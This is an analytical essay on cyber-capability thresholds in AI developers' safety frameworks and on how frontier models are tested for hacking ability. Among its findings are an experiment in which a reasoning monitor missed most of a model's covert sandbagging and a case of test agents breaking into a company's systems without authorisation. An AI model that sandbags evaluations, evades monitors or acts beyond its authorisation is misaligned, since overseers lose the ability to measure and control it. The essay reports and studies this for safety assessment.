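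Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now has no cyber threshold. Versions up to 2.2, in May 2025, treated cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without a fixed threshold. They suggested tiered access or phased release for models that were strong in this area, which is roughly what the company did with Mythos. The tiers for cyber offence are now in a separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law. Anthropic says it keeps them separate so that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* stays focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Yet cyber operations are among the four risks that Anthropic wants legislators to cover, and it is hard to see why a danger on that list doesn't belong in the company's main policy.

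### Where the wording changes the answer

A model that makes a competent hacker ten times faster but can't complete an attack alone would probably cross the thresholds set by Google DeepMind and Microsoft, since both depend on how much the model helps a person. It might not count as High at OpenAI, whose threshold refers to "automating". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised this objection to the 2025 text, arguing that models might "massively boost humans" well before they automate anything. OpenAI has since partly closed the gap in its legal document, where the middle tier also refers to substantial uplift for small organisations.

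"Without human intervention" describes how the model works once it has a goal, regardless of who chose the goal. A criminal who types a one-sentence instruction and leaves the model to carry it out has not intervened. OpenAI treats a model that attacks someone without any such instruction as a separate danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) required protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. By then, the company had already seen such unauthorised actions when agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

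The thresholds also depend on how well defended the target is. A model that could break into only neglected systems would not count as Critical under OpenAI's framework, and those systems would not fit Meta's description of a corporate network. But some water utilities are neglected, and an attack on one might do more harm than an attack on a well-defended bank. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for fully automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, but the 2025 text in the table does not. One reason to focus on hardened targets is that attackers can already break into weak ones, so a model adds less. This is true for any single victim, but a model that attacked thousands of weak organisations at once would add a great deal.

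Uplift also needs a baseline. If developers compare each new model with whatever is already on the market, the first dangerous model provides large uplift and the next almost none, even if its safeguards are worse. Meta's wording has this problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes Meta's levels as depending on how far a model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and a model can't uniquely enable what a competitor's product already allows. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for known biological weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel ones uses the best AI models of 2023. In February 2025, Google DeepMind also put a number on cyber uplift, which was cutting an attacker's costs or resources by a factor of ten or more, but it dropped the figure that September.

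xAI's limit is the odd one out. It measures whether the model refuses, so a model of any strength could pass if it refused reliably enough. For a weak model that is harmless. For one that can build zero-day exploits, an attacker who gets one request in 20 answered may need only to ask 20 times.

### How many is "many"?

The same commentary called OpenAI's High threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. Much of the Critical threshold's wording is open to interpretation. "Many" could mean five products or five hundred, and "hardened" could mean a default installation with current patches or the best defences available. It is also unclear whether a web browser, which runs on most of the world's computers, is a "critical system" in the way that a power station's controls are.

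OpenAI had to settle such questions for Astra. Its own specialists watched the model successfully attack one browser and one operating-system kernel, both with strong protections. Irregular, an outside testing firm, saw it exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. A strict reading of the threshold could have kept the model at High because of that result, but OpenAI took the more cautious view and rated it Critical. *Path to Astra* also describes the threshold more loosely than OpenAI had originally written it, replacing "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and omitting the phrase about all severity levels.

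So the vagueness led to caution in this case, as it had on 7 August, when OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But a company under more commercial pressure could use the same words to reach the opposite result, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

Developers defend flexible wording by arguing that nobody knows enough yet to be exact. Anthropic writes that it can't say in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It admits that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Google DeepMind expects its critical levels to change as its analysis develops. OpenAI bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence because a test may be flawed, and it treats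 any single result as a lower limit on what a model might do in practice. These are good reasons not to tie a threshold to one test. OpenAI has already retired the two tests it used for High cyber ability because its models had come close to the maximum score.

These reasons do less to justify leaving "many" and "hardened" undefined. A developer could keep the general wording but publish, before testing a model, how it will interpret those words: how many products, with which protections switched on, and within what limits on time and computing power. Meta takes a small step in that direction by giving a fully patched network as an example. OpenAI does something similar for biology. In the Astra system card, it set a preliminary line for each of several new tests after consulting 14 outside experts, though it acknowledged that such lines are hard to draw. But in the cybersecurity chapter,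 it reported scores and expert findings, then stated its belief that the model met the threshold. Developers would need to revise lines for cybersecurity often, but the revisions would at least be public.

OpenAI could add them when it revises its *Preparedness Framework*. It announced the revision in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the old level to assess models for Critical cyber ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Such reviews can catch dangers that a single capability threshold misses, but the reviewers still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

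## How is a model tested against the threshold, and what have the tests found?

No single test matches the wording of a threshold such as OpenAI's, so developers combine several kinds. More realistic tests generally cover fewer targets. The easiest to run are small artificial puzzles, which testers can give to every new model and mark automatically. The most realistic are attempts to break real products, which take days and need expert supervision, so a developer may manage only a few.

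### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers give the model a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a piece of text, the flag, which the model must find and return. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public collection taken from four hacking competitions, and the model solved all of them every time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, has its own set of challenges. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

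The perfect score on Cybench means that the test is saturated, so it can't show which of the best models is stronger or how much the next one improves. AISI ran into the same problem with a more refined measure, the length of puzzle that a model solves 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. In February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Then Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles, which take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), which AISI had set low to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure.

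Each puzzle also tests one skill at a time and has a planted solution, whereas a real intruder has to work out whether there is any way in. A model that cannot solve such puzzles is unlikely to meet OpenAI's or Meta's threshold, but solving them is not enough to show that a model meets either one.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which university researchers released in the spring of 2026. Both use real flaws that the software's maintainers have already repaired. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the faulty code and the patch, and a program checks how far it gets on a scale of 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code it chooses. ExploitGym has 898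 flaws, spread across V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller projects. In this test, the model must run unauthorised code, and a second model must confirm that it used the intended flaw.

Mythos Preview reached the top of the ExploitBench scale on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Cheng and colleagues compared in the same set-up reached it on any flaw. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit per task and several standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview built 157 intended exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, built 15.

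Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated the score. A test is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data, so the model may recall a solution instead of working it out. On one task, full marks can reflect either recall or original work. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, later flaw and used it to take control of the program, which ExploitBench's scoring rules allow. Mythos Preview had produced a more reliable exploit for the original flaw than any publicly known, by a route that one of ExploitBench's creators had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

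To separate skill from memory, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber work, scored 11.5%. Memory may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100% on the original test. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, whereas the original test also gives marks for partial progress. But Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol on flaws it could not have memorised, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

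Anthropic took similar care in a third test, on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It used 12 attacks, all of which came to light after its models' training data ended. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could exploit all 12 in simulation, for a notional $35 million. But a test can still saturate when its material is new to the model. OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The programs were written privately to avoid contamination, and Astra still solved 99.2% of the test within four attempts.

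On ExploitGym, Astra's success rate was 42.4%, against 30.3% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Many of the software flaws that the benchmark uses may be impossible to exploit fully. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow code execution, even with the standard protections off. If that limit applies to OpenAI's slightly different version, Astra's score is already about two thirds of the maximum.

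In all these tests except SRE-Bench and the one on smart contracts, the testers tell the model where the flaw is, and the target is often only part of a product. In Anthropic's test on the browser Firefox, for example, Carlini and colleagues counted 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. However, they had removed the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, and according to Anthropic's system card, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still beat its predecessors, and it used four flaws in total across both versions of the test. The 181 exploits are therefore evidence that the model was reliable, but not that it could exploit 181 different flaws or take over a complete browser.

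### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether a model can join many steps into one attack. AISI's corporate range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in ordinary office systems, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

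Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network. The success rates of 6 in 10 and 3 in 10 are therefore not the odds of taking over a real company or power station. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

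The builders of such ranges also plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, that has no planted route and whose design went through a security review. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The network belongs to a fictional research company. UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* describes its single sign-on system, separate administrator workstation and encrypted internal traffic. The model must obtain the encrypted form of the administrator's password.

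GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median was about 15 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any.

These are the strongest public results on networks, but they too have limits. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services or real users. It also had no security team, so the test could not show whether the models would have been detected. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that Zero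 Energy was probably better defended than many real corporate networks. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Testing a model on flaws that nobody knew about (zero-days) avoids contamination, because the model can't have memorised the answers. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for turning to zero-days. They put Mythos Preview in a sealed environment with a real program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Another copy of the model then checked each report. Human experts examined 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

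That agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining thousands of findings are serious. Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical. Outsiders could not check most of the findings in April, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic kept the details secret. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of the documents. Once Anthropic releases those documents, anyone will be able to use the fingerprints to confirm that it had them in April, but not that they are correct.

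In a broader search, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and another earlier model had taken control of none. That is about one success per 700 entry points, but nobody knows how many of them contain an exploitable flaw, so the model's success rate on those that do is unknown.

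Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found much stronger evidence of a leap in building exploits than in finding flaws. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13 months). It had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had disclosed. In May the number was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. Tests on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also gave little sign of a leap in finding flaws. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence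 that it had done notably better than the earlier tools.

### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

The security firm AISLE gave eight small, cheap open-weight models the code behind Anthropic's published examples. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. One of the eight recovered the core of the OpenBSD flaw, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Vidoc Security also attempted a replication, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

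The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models received not only the right part of the code but also a description of the vulnerability and hints about the kind of mistake to look for. The test therefore shows that a small model knows enough to recognise the flaw when given the relevant code and hints, but not that it could have found those lines among the millions in an operating system. Because the test consists only of faulty code, it also can't detect a model that flags everything. Someone using such a model might have to search through ten thousand flagged pieces of code to find one that is dangerous.

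AISLE then addressed the first of these gaps. For *System Over Model*, it built a simple tool with which small models scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. The tool found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated runs. The work also turned up new FreeBSD flaws, which the maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence, because AISLE already knew about the first flaw. AISLE says that its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities accounted for three FreeBSD security advisories in a release cycle in which three others credited Anthropic.

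So the ability to find serious flaws was probably less exclusive to Mythos than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The replications are much weaker evidence about exploits, because recognising the FreeBSD flaw is much easier than building a working attack on it, as Mythos Preview did. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working exploits, so AISLE's results don't show that small open-weight models are close to it. They do mean that a developer can't assume only the largest models could find a hidden flaw.

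### Astra against a browser and an operating system

To test Astra, OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

Astra succeeded against the browser after 29 hours. It combined several previously unknown flaws into an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours in all to exploit the operating system. It started with an ordinary user's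 account and gained full control of the machine, so the result does not show that it could have broken in from outside.

These trials avoid most of the weaknesses of the tests above, because nobody had planted a flaw or told the model where to look, and it could not have memorised the answers. But a trial of this kind covers very few targets. OpenAI wrote that it had tested Astra on hardened software "including" the browser and the operating-system kernel, so there may have been other targets on which Astra's results are unknown. OpenAI has also, sensibly, withheld the products' names while people may still be running vulnerable versions, but until it names them, outsiders can't judge how well protected the products were.

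Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, had more targets but less realistic ones. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to run code, read files and filter network traffic, and all but one involve zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke one. Astra did best on software for running code, breaking four of five targets, and broke five of the fourteen targets that read files. OpenAI surrounds such software with further layers of protection, so breaking one target would not be enough to escape from its systems.

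### Why Irregular's results looked different

Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, used a larger collection of real software and hardware called FrontierCyber. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. One flaw Astra found would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, which Irregular classes as Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

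An outside tester had seen a similar limit with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model found no new exploits in a difficult sandbox escape test when the sandbox was properly configured and had modern patches.

Irregular's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, because the two tested different things and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. If OpenAI had stopped its browser trial after 29 hours, the result would have looked much like Irregular's, a successful attack on a browser without all its protections. The effort may also have differed. OpenAI let Astra use the web and many copies of itself for 41 hours on one product, while Irregular worked without public internet access, and the system card does not give the time allowed for each challenge. One success is enough to show that a model can break a particular product, while a failure shows only that it did not do so under those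 conditions.

OpenAI's trials tested Astra in depth and Irregular's tested it more broadly, but neither set showed exploits in "many" hardened systems, which is the first of the two conditions for the "Critical" threshold. To conclude that Astra met this condition, OpenAI had to infer that a model able to break two well-protected products could break many others. The inference is reasonable, because the two products, a browser and an operating-system kernel, are among the most closely examined kinds of program. Irregular's result is a good reason not to take "Critical" to mean that Astra can break into anything.

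There was less evidence for the second condition, that the model can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal, when OpenAI released Astra. The closest test was Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. Astra completed 9 of its 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The results from Zero Energy three months later were better evidence. AISI described that network as hardened, and no one had planned a route through it. UNIAN reported that AISI saw GPT-6.2 Astra use experimental methods new to it from any AI. Because GPT-6 Astra also solved the range every time, the December results make OpenAI's September rating look more justified than it did then. The results would be stronger evidence if a security team had been trying to stop the models.

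Almost all of these tests have the model working alone, which suits OpenAI's wording better than Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's, whose thresholds depend on how much a model helps a person. To measure that help, known as uplift, testers would have to compare attackers who have the model with similar attackers who don't. The closest evidence for Mythos Preview is an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. That suggests large uplift for novices, but the engineers worked at the company that built the model, and Carlini and colleagues did not report how often the request failed.

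### How quickly the scores have risen

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original flaws | Full control on 21 of 41 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | – | 11.5% | 39% |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 (17%) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | – | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | – | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 29% | 27% | 59% |
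| Zero Energy, completed runs | – | None | 11 of 11 |

Comparisons between companies are rough. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview had two hours per task, whereas OpenAI limited tokens but not time. The comparison between Sol and Astra is more reliable because the same testers ran both models in each row. Astra did better on every test, and by the widest margins on those with new or unknown flaws. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

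Anthropic's later models improved by smaller steps. Mythos 5, released in June, averaged 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, according to Epoch AI's compilation. Anthropic reported that its successor, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's own cyber tests. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical and called them its most capable models for cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had now rated three models as Critical, all within three months of the first such rating.

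### What a disappointing score can hide

A test measures what a model did, which may be less than it can do. Testers call getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation", and they do it by, for instance, giving the model better tools, more time or more attempts. AISI limited each attempt at its two older ranges to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they reached the limit. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Epoch AI points out that the Mythos Preview AISI tested first was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. This difference misled some of the people who concluded that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

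Testers usually switch a model's safeguards off or use a version with fewer restrictions, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI notes that its published exploit results for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the product ordinary customers use. The scores may therefore overstate what most users can get from the model. They may also understate what the model can do, which is the more serious error for a capability threshold.

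A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether it could detect this, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. With Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

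Astra was following instructions in that experiment, and OpenAI did not report that the model had held back in the cyber tests. Sandbagging can't explain a success, because a model can't fake a working exploit. But a later model could score poorly by hiding its ability, so low scores alone would be weak evidence that a rating below Critical was right.

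## Does the ability to break into systems amount to the ability to cripple them?

Breaking into a company's computers is only part of the work of shutting the company down. Suppose a gang wants to stop a large parcel company from delivering anything for a month. The gang needs a motive and a model that will help. The attackers must get into the company's network, spread through it, find the computers that deliveries depend on and stay unnoticed until they are ready to act. Then they must stop those computers and keep them stopped while the company's staff work to restore them. Failure at any step can save the company, and AI helps much more with some steps than with others.

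### From a willing attacker to a lasting shutdown

Few attackers want to cripple a company for long. Ransomware gangs want a payment, which a ruined company can't make, and spies want to stay hidden. Governments may want to do damage but have to consider retaliation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models a state's attack on a large American electricity company. It assumes that the attackers would aim for billions of dollars in losses but avoid damage that would certainly bring retaliation. AI makes the necessary skills easier to obtain, so more of the people who do want to cause damage could attempt it. But it doesn't give anyone a motive, and it does little to protect attackers from arrest.

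The gang also needs access to the model. OpenAI tested how often Astra would complete a request for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. The gang might therefore try to take over a vetted user's account, which OpenAI includes in its threat model. If an open-weight model of equal strength existed, the gang would not need such an account.

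AI has most clearly made attacks easier at the first step, getting in. Models can now find unknown flaws, build exploits for them, and write phishing messages that trick staff into giving up their passwords. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which automated phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click a link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing managed 12%. Fully hardened targets are still difficult, as Irregular's results for Astra showed. But attackers need only one way into a large company, and they have thousands of employees and machines to try.

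Once inside, the gang has to spread from the first computer to others, usually by gaining an administrator's powers. Murray and colleagues point out that a gang that fails to spread may lock only a trivial part of the network. Spreading used to require a skilled person, but models can now do it on simulated networks. Finding the systems that matter is harder to automate. The parcel company could manage without most of its office laptops, but not without its sorting machines or its database of parcel destinations. A model can read manuals and configuration files much faster than a person can, but some of what it needs to know may not be written down. Attackers who misjudge the network may also overlook the backups.

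Defenders have become better at noticing intruders, and attackers have responded by moving faster. According to figures from the security firm Secureworks, cited by Murray and colleagues, ransomware gangs spent an average of 4.5 days inside a network in 2022 and less than 24 hours in 2023. A model that works without a break makes it easier to move fast. It is less clear that models are good at hiding. In one set of Irregular's tests, Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% at evasion.

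An intruder who controls an ordinary computer can easily stop it from working. Ransomware already encrypts files automatically, so AI can do little to make this step easier. Industrial machinery is harder to disrupt, because the attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the software.

AI probably helps attackers least with keeping systems down once the victim starts to recover. A cleverer exploit would not have slowed Maersk's ten-day recovery from NotPetya. Attackers can prolong a shutdown by destroying backups, and a model may help them find those backups. But the company can keep copies offline, do some of its work by hand and use AI to speed up repairs.

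### Turning the steps into probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose that developers estimate such risks with a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how likely an outcome is when its causes are uncertain. Each node is a variable with a few possible states, such as how well a company monitors its computers. An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second. A node with no incoming arrows has a starting probability for each state. Every other node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes that influence it.

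Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of large companies monitor their networks well, and that an intruder goes unnoticed in 20% of those companies and 70% of the others. The overall chance of going unnoticed is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 50%. If investigators learn that an intruder went unnoticed at a particular company, the chance that the company monitors its network well falls from 40% to 16% (0.08 divided by 0.5). A company with poor monitoring may well have poor backups too, so a Bayesian network that links the two would also give a higher chance of a long shutdown.

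The probabilities come from records of past incidents, reports on what attackers are doing, tests of AI models and expert judgement. Because data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it were a set of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. As real data accumulate, they can outweigh the estimate. The network's main output is a probability for each level of risk, and the levels might be low, medium, high and intolerable. Analysts can also change one input to see how much the result changes, or start from a bad outcome and work back to its most likely causes.

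The paper offers a method but no definitive threshold. Its worked example is phishing, which is mainly a way of getting into a system, so the example provides little evidence about whether an intruder could keep a company shut down. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data for a complex network, and that security firms, whose reports are a major source, may exaggerate threats to increase demand. They also regard what counts as intolerable as a question for society that statistics can't settle.

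Murray and colleagues, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, went further and estimated the risk from nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to sabotage of a power company by a state. For each one, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To get the chance of success, they multiplied the chances of passing each necessary step, taking the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general procedure, which starts from a world where AI gives attackers no real help and then estimates how AI would change each factor.

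Their estimate of how often a ten-person gang attacks small firms shows how rough the inputs are. They supposed that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. That averages 4.25 days per attempt, or about 150 attempts a year after allowing for inefficiency. They also calculated that the gang must make about 350 attempts if each member has three or four successes a year and 10% of attempts succeed. At the same success rate, it must make 400 if it needs a ransom every month and only 30% of successful attacks lead to payment. They settled on 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500. The two higher estimates are not independent checks on each other, because both depend on the 10% success rate.

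To estimate the effect of AI on this kind of attack, the team asked nine security experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular benchmark tasks. For the other eight kinds, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the part of five different experts. By these estimates, the best models of late 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine kinds of attack. But on the one kind that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

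The results are also out of date. The team's most extreme case was a model that could solve every task in two benchmarks, including Cybench. Four months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it.

The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions probably make the risk look too high. But the model probably understates the risk from very large losses, because experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average.

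### An illustration with invented numbers

A simplified version of the same calculation shows which steps matter most. Suppose 50 groups have both the will and the model, and each makes 20 serious attempts a year to shut down a large company for several weeks. That makes 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that 20% of attempts get in, 50% of those spread, 40% of those reach the essential systems, 25% of those stay unnoticed for long enough, 50% of those cause a shutdown and 10% of shutdowns outlast the first attempts at recovery. If each lasting shutdown costs $2 billion, the expected loss is:

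1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 billion = $1 billion a year

This corresponds to one lasting shutdown every two years. It leaves out the cost of shorter ones.

| What changes | Lasting shutdowns per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | $1 billion |
| Every attempt gets in (20% becomes 100%) | 2.5 | $5 billion |
| Defenders notice more intruders (25% unnoticed becomes 5%) | 0.1 | $0.2 billion |
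| Both of the above | 0.5 | $1 billion |
| Ten times as many attempts | 5 | $10 billion |

A model that could break into anything would raise the loss only fivefold here, because one attempt in five already got in. Better detection could cancel the whole increase. If only 1% of attempts on hardened targets got in at the start, the same model would raise the loss a hundredfold. This is a good reason for developers to write their thresholds around hardened targets.

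The number of attempts has no such ceiling, and AI may have its largest effect there. Murray and colleagues found that a ransomware gang was limited by its members' time, not by a shortage of vulnerable firms. Much of that time went on work after the break-in, such as moving through the network and finding backups. GPT-6.2 Astra completed an attack on AISI's hardest simulated network for a median of $168. If a gang could replace days of skilled work at anything like that price, it could make many more attempts, even if it got no better at each one.

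Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used a coding agent built on a much weaker AI model against 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. The criminal stole data and demanded up to $500,000, but did not need to stop any of the victims from operating.

### One flaw in many companies

Expected loss is a poor measure of catastrophic risk when many companies can shut down together. If 100 large companies each have a 1% chance per year of a shutdown that costs $2 billion, the total expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the shutdowns are independent, the chance that ten or more companies shut down in the same year is less than one in ten million.

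Now suppose all 100 companies depend on the same program, and the 1% is the chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it before anyone can install a patch. Nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 100 companies shut down and together lose $200 billion, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The expected loss is still $2 billion a year, so you can't tell the two situations apart from that figure alone.

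Real companies fall between these extremes because they use different versions of a program and protect it in different ways. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. This probability is the more useful number for a threshold about catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's three scenarios

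The three catastrophic scenarios that OpenAI considered before releasing Astra depend on different parts of the path from entry to lasting damage.

A self-spreading exploit uses each infected computer to attack others, so a gang no longer has to make a separate attempt on every company. If the number of infected computers doubled every hour, one would become about a million in 20 hours, and defenders would have little time to react. The attacker would also lose control over who is harmed, which should deter some gangs and governments, though it did not prevent NotPetya. The spread can still fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill at finding flaws. In 2017 a security researcher largely halted WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading.

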